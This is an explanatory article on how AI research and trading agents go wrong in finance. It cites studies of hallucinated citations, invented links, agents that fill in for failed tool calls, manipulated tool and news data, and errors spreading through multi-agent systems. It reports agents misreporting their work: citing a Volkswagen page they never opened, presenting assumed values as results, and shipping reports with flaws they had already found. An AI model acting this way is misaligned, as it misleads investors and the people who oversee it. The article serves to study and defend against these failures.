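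### Claims that the cited page does not support

The analysts' 100 reports came from two research firms, which the paper calls Firm A and Firm B, and covered 25 companies in technology, finance and health care over two quarters. The agents wrote matching reports in each firm's format after the originals had appeared, so their instructions barred them from citing anything newer than the originals. Nearly all their citations were within that limit.

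Haque and colleagues then checked the agents' citations in three steps:

1. GPT-5 split each report into single claims and noted the link attached to each one.
2. A program downloaded the cited page, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the page supported the claim.
3. If the download failed, GPT-4o searched the web for the cited source and compared it with the claim.

Claims missing from the cited source counted as hallucinations. A claim counted as unverifiable if its link was too general, led to a page whose content keeps changing, or did not open.

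| Agent | Hallucinated, Firm A format | Unverifiable, Firm A format | Hallucinated, Firm B format | Unverifiable, Firm B format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.2% | 2.9% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemini | 17.3% | 13.1% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Perplexity | 18.5% | 5.9% | 17.2% | 1.7% |
| Grok | 34.1% | 12.7% | 45.7% | 13.7% |

The reports contained between 19 and 30 claims on average, so a report from OpenAI's agent would contain about three claims that the cited source did not support, and one from Grok would contain six to nine.

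Gemini's hallucination rate is lower in the second format only because many more of its links were unverifiable. The checker confirmed 45.0% of its claims there, down from 69.6%. Comparing agents requires both columns, since an agent can lower its hallucination rate by citing pages that nobody can check.

The largest group of unsupported numbers was ESG ratings for OpenAI's agent (31%) and figures from financial statements, such as revenue and net income, for Grok (23%) and Perplexity (24%). ESG ratings score a company's environmental, social and governance record. Investors can look up the financial statement figures in a 10-K or 10-Q, so those errors are easy to correct.

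A link to a reputable site doesn't guarantee that a claim is correct either. Haque and colleagues sorted the cited sites into high-trust ones, such as the SEC and Reuters, and low-trust ones, such as the social network X. In the Firm A format, 88% of the OpenAI agent's links went to high-trust sites, compared with 55% of Grok's. But the wrong date for the Amazon inquiry came with a link to a British government page.

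The checker also depends on downloads, and its third step helps only when a download visibly fails. If a website sends a block page instead of the article, GPT-4.1 may read the block page and mark a sound citation as unsupported. Some of the hallucinations counted in the table could therefore be errors caused by silent failures in the checking software.

The professional reports are a poor baseline here because analysts often cite no sources. Haque and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 search the web for evidence on each claim. It confirmed 75.93% of Firm A's claims, found conflicting evidence for 4.72% and could not settle the rest. Some of the conflicts came from rounding or from sources that disagreed. In one, the analysts wrote that Johnson & Johnson paid $6 billion for the drug company Momenta, while the announcement implied $6.5 billion. The percentages reported for Firm B add up to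 only about 56%, so they are incomplete. The analysts' 4.72% counts claims that web sources contradict, while an agent's 11.2% counts claims that do not appear on the cited page, so the two figures cannot show who makes more mistakes.

### True claims that the agent never looked up

Links alone cannot show whether an agent opened a source. For *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) had the agents' records of tool calls and results, so they could compare each claim with what the agent had received. They tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and supplies its tools. The 230 test questions, 189 of them in Chinese, came from real requests to a financial service.

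Their audit asks two questions about each claim. Does anything in the agent's record support it? And does outside evidence confirm or contradict it? The answers give four outcomes, shown here with Northmere examples:

| Outcome | In the agent's record | Outside evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Judged separately | Sales of $212.4 million, from the 10-Q the agent opened |
| True but ungrounded | No | Confirms it | The correct debt figure, though the agent never opened the filing |
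| Unverified | No | Settles nothing | A rumoured supply contract |
| Hallucinated | No | Contradicts it | Sales growth of 9%, when the unopened filing gives 2% |

Only 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, depending on the combination. But financial answers contain many claims, so between 0.9% and 47.0% of answers had at least one hallucinated claim. That share rose from an average of 12.2% for simple lookups to 19.6% for the most complex requests.

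OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the company's Codex harness, had the lowest rate of answers containing a hallucinated claim, at 0.9%. However, 14.78% of its claims were true but ungrounded. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the Pi harness, the figures were 41.7% and 1.48%. An investor would rather have Astra's answers, but if Astra attached a filing to a figure it had remembered, the citation would misstate the figure's source, and the next remembered figure might be out of date. The audit compared claims with the agent's record, not with the links in the answer, so it does not show how often such miscitations occurred.

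When Zhou and colleagues ran three models in the same three harnesses, the harness accounted for 28.6% of the variation in true-but-ungrounded claims and the model for 8.8%. One reason may be that some combinations of model and harness often didn't use their tools. Claude Opus 5.5 made no recorded tool call for 56.5% of the questions in Codex, but for only 5.7% in Pi. Both harnesses got the same questions, so this difference can't be explained by some questions, such as requests to explain a term, needing no lookup.

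These rates are far below those of Haque and colleagues, mostly because they measure something else. The true figure for Amazon's shares counts as a hallucination under the JPMorganChase definition because the cited article lacks it, but it would not count here, where a hallucinated claim must be false as well as absent from the record. The models were also about a year newer, but comparing the two studies does not show how much citations have improved.

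The definition excludes silent failures in which a tool returns bad data. For example, if a price tool returns an old price with the status "ok" and the agent repeats it, the claim counts as grounded because the agent did receive that number. Zhou and colleagues can still deduct marks for the factual error, but they do not count it in the hallucination rate. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent handles bad tool data well.

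An agent can write something false even with good data. When asked about the toy maker Pop Mart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 retrieved a JPMorgan note from August 2026 that showed the shares down 18% for the year, and a September price that implied a fall of about 17%. It then wrote that the shares were up 16.6%. The number is close apart from its sign, so this looks like a slip in the writing, which better error messages from the tools would not have prevented.

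### Dead links and invented links

A program can count faults like the nonexistent press release by checking whether each link opens. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 links from ten models and agents. The links came from answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese, on subjects including finance.

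A link that fails to open may still have been good when the agent found it, because web pages disappear all the time. To separate the two cases, the researchers looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive that has been saving copies of web pages for decades:

1. If the address returned an error or no connection, they counted the link as non-resolving. They made an exception for code 403, which usually means that a site has blocked the program.
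2. If the archive held a copy from any date, they called the link stale, meaning that the page once existed.
3. If the archive held no copy, they called the link hallucinated.

Between 5% and 18% of links did not resolve, and between 3% and 13% were hallucinated by this test. Five of the ten systems show the range:

| System | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
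| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

A long list of sources is not evidence of careful research. Gemini's deep research agent gave 113 links per question, so a typical report contained about 15 addresses with no trace in the archive. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links, of which one or two had no trace.

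The split between stale and hallucinated links may also reflect how a system works. A stale link suggests that the agent took a real address from an outdated search index. GPT-4.1 had no stale links, which would fit a model that writes some addresses from memory. But 5.4% of its 336 links is only 18, too few to show much about how it produces links.

The archive test can err in both directions. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so some links counted as hallucinated probably led to real pages. Recent press releases from small companies are likely examples, and financial reports cite many such pages. The test can also miss an invented address if the site redirects every unknown address to its home page. Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, but they acknowledge that gaps in the archive push the rates up, so it is safer to treat the figures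 as estimates.

Their exception for code 403 was sound. When they opened a sample of 383 addresses that returned this code in a real browser, 99.7% led to a live page or to a paywall or block on a working site. A checker without this exception would have wrongly rejected many good citations.

Models may produce working links more easily for financial subjects than for most others. In a second test, which covered 168,021 links from three models, 5.4% of the links for business questions did not resolve, the lowest share among 32 fields, compared with 11.4% for theology. All these systems date from 2025 or earlier. In a further experiment, Rao and colleagues found that a model can repair many of its own links if it has a tool to test them. But a citation needs more than a working link, since the article that Haque and colleagues' agent cited for Amazon's share count also opened.

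### The Volkswagen page that the agent never opened

Rao and colleagues suspect that agents invent addresses by blending parts of ones they have seen, but they had no access to the agents' internal records. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had such records for 800 runs in which agents carried out research projects from first idea to final report. One run, by an agent using MiniMax M3, closely matches what Rao and colleagues suspect.

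The agent was comparing ESG ratings of companies in developed countries with those of companies in the European Union's emerging markets, to see which group rating firms disagreed about more. Its report listed scores for Volkswagen from six rating firms, including a B from MSCI and a 72 from EcoVadis, and cited a page on Volkswagen's website as the "primary source".

The log contains no request for that page. It does contain repeated failed requests for two others:

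| Page | End of the address | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| First page requested | `sustainability/ratings-159` | 15 failed requests |
| Second page requested | `esg-ratings-19353` | 10 failed requests |
| Page cited in the report | `esg-ratings-159` | No request |

The cited address combines "esg-ratings", from the start of one failed ending, with the number at the end of the other. The agent may have assembled it from the two, but the log isn't enough to prove this.

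Fei and colleagues think that the six scores came from search results or from the model's memory. Some may be correct. The raters disagreed more about Volkswagen than about any other company in the data, so the scores strongly influenced the agent's conclusion that disagreement was no greater in the emerging markets. A reader would have taken them for Volkswagen's own published figures. An honest report would have said that the ratings page did not open and that the scores came from elsewhere.

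In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents that kept retrying a visibly failed call fabricated relatively rarely, but the Volkswagen run shows that retrying does not guarantee an honest report. When that agent began writing, it still lacked information and had some numbers it could use to fill the gap.

In another run, the same model was pooling results from published trials of weight gain. Its fetch tool explicitly reported that the numbers the agent needed were in images the tool could not read, and that it could not estimate them. The agent then assumed a typical weight gain, calculated averages from it, and reported a combined effect with a margin of error. The result looked precise but was based partly on assumed values, although some of the other data were genuine and the agent labelled the step a "reconstruction" in its code.

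Invented or untraceable evidence appeared in 13 of 100 runs with GLM-5.2 and 61 of 100 with GPT-5 mini. Of all 800 runs, 19.0% contained citations that did not support the sentence they accompanied. In 82.5% of all runs, the agent found a serious flaw when it reviewed its own work but delivered the report without fixing it. Another AI agent labeled these faults and agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, though the paper does not give its accuracy for each kind of fault. The projects were scientific, so the rates may not apply to investment reports.

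### Which agent in a team introduces the error

Many deep research systems divide the work among searchers, who read and summarise web pages, researchers, who turn the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator, which plans the work and assembles the report. Citation errors can arise each time one agent passes text to another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) investigated where these errors arise in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

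Their method compares each sentence that an agent writes with the material that this agent received. It leaves the original web page out of account, which keeps an agent from taking the blame for a colleague's mistake. A sentence can fail in four ways. In the examples, the orchestrator is writing about Northmere from a researcher's notes:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The orchestrator writes that sales grew 9%, and the notes contain no such figure |
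| Uncited input reliance | It repeats a debt figure for which the notes gave no source |
| Uncited output | The notes cite the 10-Q for the debt, but the orchestrator drops the citation |
| Insufficient citations | A sentence combines the 10-Q and a news article but cites only the article |

The share of faulty sentences varied widely by role:

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
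| Searcher, extracting passages | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, writing summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one document at a time made few mistakes. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarised each page separately, while AI-Q summarised all the pages from a search together, and its error rate was many times higher. A developer of a financial agent could apply this by having the model summarise each filing separately before it compares them.

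AI-Q's researcher made errors more than twice as often as its orchestrator, but 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. This is probably because the orchestrator writes the final report and leaves out much of what the researcher wrote. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citations it had lost, left incomplete or never had. When Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it source passages instead of the researcher's notes, the share of claims with adequate citations rose by 5%.

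TrajectoryKit's orchestrator got 92.5% of its sentences wrong. All of the system's agents run on a small model, gpt-oss-20b, whereas the other two systems use a much stronger model for the orchestrator. Teams that save money on the agent that writes the final text may get worse citations.

The evidence is fairly thin. It comes from 20 research questions and roughly 110 to 200 sentences per agent, and the language model that judged the sentences matched human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50. The method also assumes each agent's input is true. An orchestrator that faithfully copies a note of "no significant news" is scored as correct, even if the search failed. The method finds citations that get lost within the team of agents, but a developer would need the fetch log to find data that never arrived.

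### Two published reports of June 2026

In June 2026 false statements in two professional publications drew public attention. In both cases commentators blamed AI.

Founder Securities, a Chinese broker, told investors in a research note on the property market that a meeting of China's State Council, the national cabinet, had called on 7 June 2026 for new measures to reduce the stock of unsold homes and steady the market. According to *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), the wording matches the official account of a meeting on 7 June 2024. No such meeting took place on 7 June 2026, which was a Sunday. The nearest one was on 5 June and did not deal with property.

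A reader who searched for the quoted policy would have found it word for word on the government's website. The only error was the year, which made an old policy look like fresh news for property shares.

The newspaper says that nobody has established the cause. It reports a common view among unnamed people in the industry that complete text with a false date is typical of AI hallucination. It also describes a different explanation, in which an analyst's AI tool picked up a web page where the date had already been changed, and no person checked it afterwards. In that case, the tool call succeeded but returned a false document, and the model repeated its contents.

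The other publication was a report by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG on companies' use of AI agents, not investment research. KPMG published it in October 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others* (Constantin, 2026). The Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all told the Financial Times that the report misdescribed their AI systems.

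GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had found the inaccuracies and attributed them to AI hallucinations. The four denials are strong evidence that the statements were false or misleading, because each organisation knows which systems it uses. GPTZero's explanation is weaker evidence that AI caused the errors, because a human author can also misread a source and GPTZero benefits when people worry about AI text. Constantin reports that KPMG was investigating.

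Neither case is known to have begun with a failed tool call. A hallucinating model, a false web page, a careless author or a search that returned nothing can each produce the same sentence. Telling these causes apart would require a record of what the authors' tools requested and received.

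## How a missing input leads to a wrong investment decision

A false figure in a report causes financial harm only when someone trades on it. In an automated trading system, several agents may handle the figure between the failed tool call and the order, and each one has a chance to catch the mistake.

### One unread filing, from analyst to order

Take a second fictional company, Ostrand Valves, whose shares closed at $70 on Monday. Its guidance, the company's own profit forecast, had been $4.00 a share for next year. On Monday evening Ostrand files an 8-K that cuts the forecast to $3.00. A trading system prepares overnight for Tuesday's opening, and its filing tool returns:

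`{"status":"ok", "form":"8-K", "text":""}`

The agent that covers company fundamentals remembers the old forecast from its training data. It writes, "Management expects earnings of about $4.00 a share."

Analysts often value a share by multiplying expected earnings by a price-to-earnings multiple, the amount investors pay for each dollar of yearly profit. Investors pay more when they expect profits to grow, so a cut in guidance often lowers both the expected earnings and the multiple.

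| | Earnings per share | Multiple | Value per share | Compared with the $70 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | $4.00 | 20 | $80 | 14% higher |
| With the 8-K | $3.00 | 16 | $48 | 31% lower |

The two values are $32 apart. The wrong earnings figure accounts for $20 of this ($1.00 at a multiple of 20) and the wrong multiple for the other $12 (a difference of 4, times earnings of $3.00). Both errors come from the same missing document, because a multiple of 20 would have been reasonable if the company's profits had been on course.

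The report now moves down the chain. This version follows the design that Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *TradingAgents*, proposed for a simulated trading firm:

| Stage | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals analyst | An empty filing | Earnings of $4.00 |
| Two researchers | The analysts' reports | One argues that the shares are worth $80, the other that competition may slow growth |
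| Debate facilitator | The debate | A record that the case for buying was stronger |
| Trader | The reports and the result of the debate | A proposal to buy |
| Risk team | The trader's proposal and reasons | A limit of 5% of the fund |
| Fund manager | The risk team's discussion | An order |

In a fund of $100,000, the order buys 71 shares for $4,970. If the price then falls to $48, the fund loses $1,562, or about 1.6% of its value. The risk team never learned of the failed download, but its limit still restricted the loss.

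The market's reaction could make the mistake worse. Other investors can read the 8-K, so the shares might open at $50 on Tuesday. An agent that still values them at $80 would calculate a possible gain of 60% instead of 14%, and may buy more. A sharp fall with no news to explain it is therefore a good reason to search for filings again before buying.

### Why later agents repeat the figure

Xiao and colleagues had their agents exchange short, structured reports because long conversations can lose or distort details. Each agent takes only the information it needs and returns a finished report. This design should carry the $4.00 accurately along the chain, but it also drops the evidence that the download failed. If the 8-K had loaded and confirmed the old forecast, the analyst would have written the same sentence. The fund manager could tell the difference only by opening the filing or the fetch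 log.

Repetition can also look like confirmation. By the time the fund manager decides, the $4.00 appears in the analyst's report, the debate and the trader's proposal, and all three trace back to one empty reply. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) studied groups of agents that each held part of the evidence. After one agent deceived the others and left, honest agents could keep relaying its false evidence. The paper recommends that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from repeated relays. For Ostrand, this distinction would have shown that the figure had only one original source and that the source contained no data.

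Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far a single planted error spreads through general-purpose agent frameworks. They counted an agent as affected if it stated the error or relied on it. In their model, an unaffected agent's chance of adopting the error in one round is:

1 − (1 − *β* × *s*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *β* × *s*<sub>2</sub>) × …

Here *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the probabilities that each agent it receives input from has already adopted the error, and *β* is the chance that such an agent passes it on. For agents arranged in layers, as in a trading firm, the best fit had a *β* of 0.92 and a 0.5% chance per round that an affected agent dropped the error. In the end, 92% of these agents had adopted the error, compared with 82% in the most resistant of the four arrangements.

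Agents with other sources of information can weaken an error. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) put false posts about Apple into a trading system's social-media feed. The system had separate analysts for social media, news and fundamentals, and a coordinator that combined their outputs. When the posts were always negative, the coordinator's forecast moved roughly half as far as the social-media analyst's. The system's return over the month fell by 0.6 percentage points when 15% of the posts it read were false, and by 4.4 points when 75% were. A single agent doing the whole job lost between 5.2 and 6.2 points.

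Posts that were positive or negative at random did not lower the return. A tool that accidentally garbles data in both directions may therefore do less harm than one that loses only bad news. The unread 8-K is a one-sided error. The test covered one stock in one month with a small model, GPT-4o mini, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

A debate between agents may not help either. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one of three honest agents, then compared a debate among the three with a majority vote on their separate answers. With one agent misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. When most of the agents had read the false passage, debate sometimes beat the vote, by up to 24 points. But those questions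 tested common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement, where a model may already know the right answer, whereas neither of Ostrand's researchers can know about a forecast that changed that evening.

The error can also outlast the trade. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), an audit of academic trading systems, reports that four of them, including TradingAgents, reuse saved memories or documents without checking them. The system could retrieve the $4.00 figure from its own records next month and use it again.

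### The chance of at least one fabricated input

Ostrand's report went wrong because of one call, and a full analysis may need a hundred. Suppose each call has a probability *p* of failing silently, the model fabricates after a share *f* of those failures, and the system makes *n* calls. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one fabricated input is:

1 − (1 − *p* × *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

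With *p* at 2%, *f* at 14% and 100 calls, this gives 1 − 0.9972<sup>100</sup>, or about 24%. The 2% is an assumption, and the 14% is the fabrication rate Sethi and colleagues found across signalled and silent failures together. The rate for silent failures alone was about 18.6%, which raises the result to 31%.

The table uses 18.6% for *f* and varies the assumed failure rate:

| Calls that fail silently | Chance of a fabricated input in 100 calls | In 300 calls |
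|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 24% |
| 2% | 31% | 67% |

Most inputs can't change an investment decision. The invented profit forecast reversed Ostrand's rating, but an invented founding date would have left it unchanged. If one input in ten can change the decision, the chance of a decisive fabrication in 100 calls is just under 4%, rather than 31%. That is still high for a fund that makes hundreds of such decisions a year.

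### When many calls fail together

The formula treats call failures as independent. In practice, calls share data vendors, usage limits and network connections, so one failure makes others more likely. In an extreme case with the same average failure rate of 2%, the vendor has a fault on one day in 50 and every call on that day fails silently.

| | Independent failures | Shared outage |
|---|---|---|
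| Reports with at least one fabricated input | 31% | 2% |
| Fabricated inputs in an affected report | 1.2 on average | 19 on average |
| Fabricated inputs across all reports | 0.37 per report | 0.37 per report |

When an outage affects many reports at once, a firm that checks one report a day might find nothing for weeks and then have a day on which every report is wrong. It would find errors sooner if the failures were independent. Fabrications are probably also correlated, since the same model with the same prompt may react to identical empty replies in the same way.

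Shared faults also weaken diversification, the practice of spreading money over many companies so that individual mistakes partly cancel. Suppose a fund holds 50 companies in equal amounts, and each valuation has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 20%. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the typical error for the whole fund is:

20% × √(1/50 + 49/50 × *ρ*)

This is 2.8% if the errors are independent (*ρ* = 0) and 11.2% if *ρ* is 0.3. Owning more companies would hardly reduce the second figure.

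A silent fault at a popular news vendor could affect many investors' accounts at once. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, point out that agents with similar instructions and the same news feed may place the same trade at the same moment, though their tests used deliberately false news rather than an outage. Robinhood now lets customers connect outside AI agents that trade shares for them, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed.

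### What false inputs did to trading results

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) also manipulated inputs deliberately. They ran trading agents on historical October prices for about 100 large US-listed companies. Each agent started with $5,000 and paid no trading costs. One agent, which chose its own tools at each step, traded under three conditions, with no added news, real news or invented news, and received genuine share prices in all three.

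| News supplied to the agent | Return for the month | Volatility (yearly rate) | Largest share of the portfolio in one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 7.81% | 13.70% | 39.17% |
| Real | 11.59% | 30.19% | 79.66% |
| Invented | 5.26% | 18.49% | 77.13% |

Missing the real news lowered the agent's return by 3.8 percentage points, and believing invented news lowered it by 6.3. False news was therefore worse than no news in this test, which supports reporting "news unavailable" rather than guessing. However, the test covered only one month of rising prices, which is too short to show how large either effect would usually be.

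In a second test, closer to an ordinary software fault, Yan and colleagues left the agent's real account alone but always showed the agent that it held zero shares of a particular company, so it kept buying more. Code that replaces a missing holding with zero could have the same effect. The agent's largest holding rose from 39% to 63% of its portfolio. Its return also rose, from 7.81% to 9.83%, so anyone judging the agent by its profit would have thought it had improved.

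The opposite error affected another agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps. The software always showed that the agent still held the shares, so the agent kept selling. It ended up with a large short position (a bet that the price would fall) in a rising market, and its $5,000 shrank to $1,928.82.

### Recommendations that no longer fit the client

An investment can also suit other people but be wrong for the person receiving the advice. *Sell Me This Stock* replayed 23-turn financial-advice conversations with eight language models, running each conversation once with sound tool data and once with data that made risky shares look safe.

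Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDrift*, an earlier version of the study with seven models, describe the set-up in more detail. Ten clients chose among ten shares, which had risk scores from 1 to 5. A cautious client's limit was 2 and a moderate client's was 3. The models' recommendations received a standard quality score called NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). It starts from a sum over the recommended list:

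sum of grade(*k*) / log<sub>2</sub>(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is a share's position in the list, and the share's grade comes from an expert ranking. Dividing the sum by the sum for the best possible list gives a score between 0 and 1. The grades are the same for every client. Amazon and the telephone company Verizon have similar grades, so swapping one for the other hardly changes the score, even if the client wanted to avoid risk.

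Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.744 with sound data and 0.723 with manipulated data, but with the manipulated data, 92.6% of its turns recommended at least one share that was too risky for the client. Across all eight models in the later version, this rate ranged from 65% to 99%.

Those percentages exaggerate the effect of the manipulation. In the earlier version, models exceeded the client's limit in 46% to 78% of turns even with sound data, partly because there were only ten shares to choose from and a single unsuitable one counted as a violation. An adjusted score that gives no credit for shares above the client's limit provides better evidence. With manipulated data, this score fell to 51% to 74% of its normal level, while the ordinary score stayed about the same.

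The models mostly treated the tools' output as correct. When they cited a risk score, they repeated the manipulated value 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet detected a problem in about 2% of turns but did not change its recommendations. Asking an agent to check its own answer failed because the check used the same bad data. On one leading model, a separate check against the model's existing knowledge flagged the data in at least 99% of turns, yet the recommendations were no more suitable than before. *Sell Me This Stock* concludes that safe use needs a suitability check based on data the agent cannot influence.

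TradeTrap and *Sell Me This Stock* are better evidence of how an accident could cause harm than of how much harm to expect. Someone who manipulates data chooses errors that point in one direction and can make the figures and headlines agree. An outage tends to leave gaps or contradictions, which an agent is more likely to notice. But a stale or misfiled value looks just as normal as a manipulated one, and the agents in these tests acted on such values without checking them. When Wu and colleagues limited the changes to one step on the five-point risk scale, 93.9% of Claude Sonnet's turns still included an unsuitable stock.

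### The United Airlines story of 2008

The best precedent for an accident with real money predates language models. On 8 September 2008, shares in United Airlines' parent company briefly lost three quarters of their value because of a news story from 2002.

The chain of events began early on Sunday, 7 September 2008, when a link to an old article headed "UAL Files for Bankruptcy" appeared among the popular business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. Google's software followed the link 19 seconds after finding it. Writing for Google, Cohen (2008) explained in *Update on United Airlines story* that Google News indexed the article as new because it had no dateline and the only date on the page was that day's.

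On Monday a reporter for an investment newsletter searched the web for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the article. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, the reporter mistook it for fresh news and posted it to Bloomberg, whose terminals supply news and prices to traders.

Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed the morning in New York time:

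| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:53 | The newsletter sends its summary to Bloomberg; the shares trade at $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply |
| 11:00 | The shares reach $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg News |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading, with the price back at about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes near $11.25 |
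| Close | The shares end at $10.92, down 11.2% from Friday |

United's shares did not recover immediately after the correction. Carvalho and colleagues used the wider stock market, an index of airline shares and the oil price to estimate where the shares would have traded without the story. United was still clearly below that estimate after three trading sessions and caught up on the seventh day. Four other large US airlines also fell by 26% to 32% at their worst that morning and closed 2.5% to 5.3% lower, although the story was not about them.

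No request failed in this chain. The page loaded and the article was genuine, but it had the wrong date, like the State Council meeting in Founder Securities' note. An agent with a working price tool could have spotted the mistake, because the article gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at about $12.

### Whether people catch the error

Firms often plan for a person to approve an agent's work before anyone trades on it. In the United case, a person handled the story but missed the clues. Tribune, which owned the Sun-Sentinel, noted that readers' comments below the article were dated 2002. It said that apparently "no one who passed this story along actually bothered to read the story itself", according to Out-Law News. Tribune had an interest in blaming others, but the 97-cent share price supports its point.

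Professional newsrooms make similar mistakes under time pressure. In April 2025, an X account with about 1,100 followers wrongly reported that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on most tariffs. Reuters and CNBC soon repeated the report, and the market rallied on it, according to WBHM's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*. Such cases become famous because the checks failed, so they don't show how often careful readers catch errors.

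*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on business problems. One problem was designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than those who worked without AI. They were solving a problem with the model's help, not reviewing a finished investment report, but like a reviewer, they had to notice that a fluent answer was wrong.

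The error in the Ostrand report would also be hard for a reviewer to catch. The $4.00 forecast was correct until Monday evening, so a reviewer who searched for it would find plenty of older articles that confirm it. The reviewer would need to check whether the company has filed anything since those articles came out, and nothing in the report prompts that check. Checking 100 tool results at two minutes each also takes more than three hours, so a reviewer will probably check a few and trust the rest.

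Wang and Saxena note that an autonomous agent can take a position based on news that no person has seen yet. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, they found none that both verifies where a news item came from and compares it with other outlets' reports.

### What firms owe their clients

Analysts still have professional and legal duties when an agent writes the report. The CFA Institute, the main international body for investment analysts, requires its members to have a reasonable and adequate basis for any recommendation, supported by appropriate research. Analysts who rely on someone else's research must also make a reasonable effort to find out whether it is sound, and the same principle would apply to an agent's draft. An analyst who signed the Ostrand report without confirming that the latest filing had loaded would struggle to meet this standard.

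In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokers, requires firms to have procedures to ensure that the facts in their research reports rest on reliable information and that price targets have a reasonable basis. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, FINRA reminded firms that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, and said that firms' supervision should cover the accuracy and reliability of the models they use. FINRA discusses AI agents separately in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It warns that agents' multi-step reasoning can make results hard to trace, and mentions logs of prompts and outputs as a useful practice.

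In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Investment advisers still owe their clients a general duty of care. In its 2019 interpretation of that duty, the SEC said advisers must investigate an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. A valuation that leaves out a profit warning is incomplete in this sense. Wang and Saxena report that US lawmakers have begun to ask the SEC how it will supervise trading by AI agents.

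The European Securities and Markets Authority said in a May 2024 statement on the use of AI in services for private investors that a firm's management is responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. Separate EU rules on published investment recommendations are stricter about sources, requiring writers to identify the important ones clearly and to say so if they doubt that a source is reliable. A report that cites an 8-K its agent failed to read could break those rules even if the figure is correct.

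## Making failures explicit to the model and the reader

Ostrand's empty 8-K reached the model with the status "ok". A few lines of code in the wrapper could have caught it, because a valid filing always contains text. Sethi and colleagues propose having the wrapper turn silent failures like this into signalled ones before the model reads them. They leave this to future work, but their results support it, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was hardly ever dishonest when the tool reported its own failure.

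### A record for every result

The wrapper can attach a short record to each tool result. If the agent asks for Northmere's loans and receives two of the four, the record might be:

```json
{
  "status": "PARTIAL",
  "reason": "2 of 4 loans received",
  "source": "filing-service/NMTL/10-Q/debt-note",
  "retrieved_at": "2026-11-02T09:14:00-05:00",
  "data_date": "2026-06-30",
  "company_id": "CIK 0009990001",
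  "items_received": 2,
  "items_expected": 4
}
```

Each field guards against a particular mistake:

| Field | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| Source address | The report credits one vendor for data that came from another |
| Retrieval time | The software reused a result from an earlier run |
| Date of the data | The "latest" filing is the previous quarter's |
| Company identifier | The figures belong to a different company |
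| Items received and expected | The list or table is incomplete |

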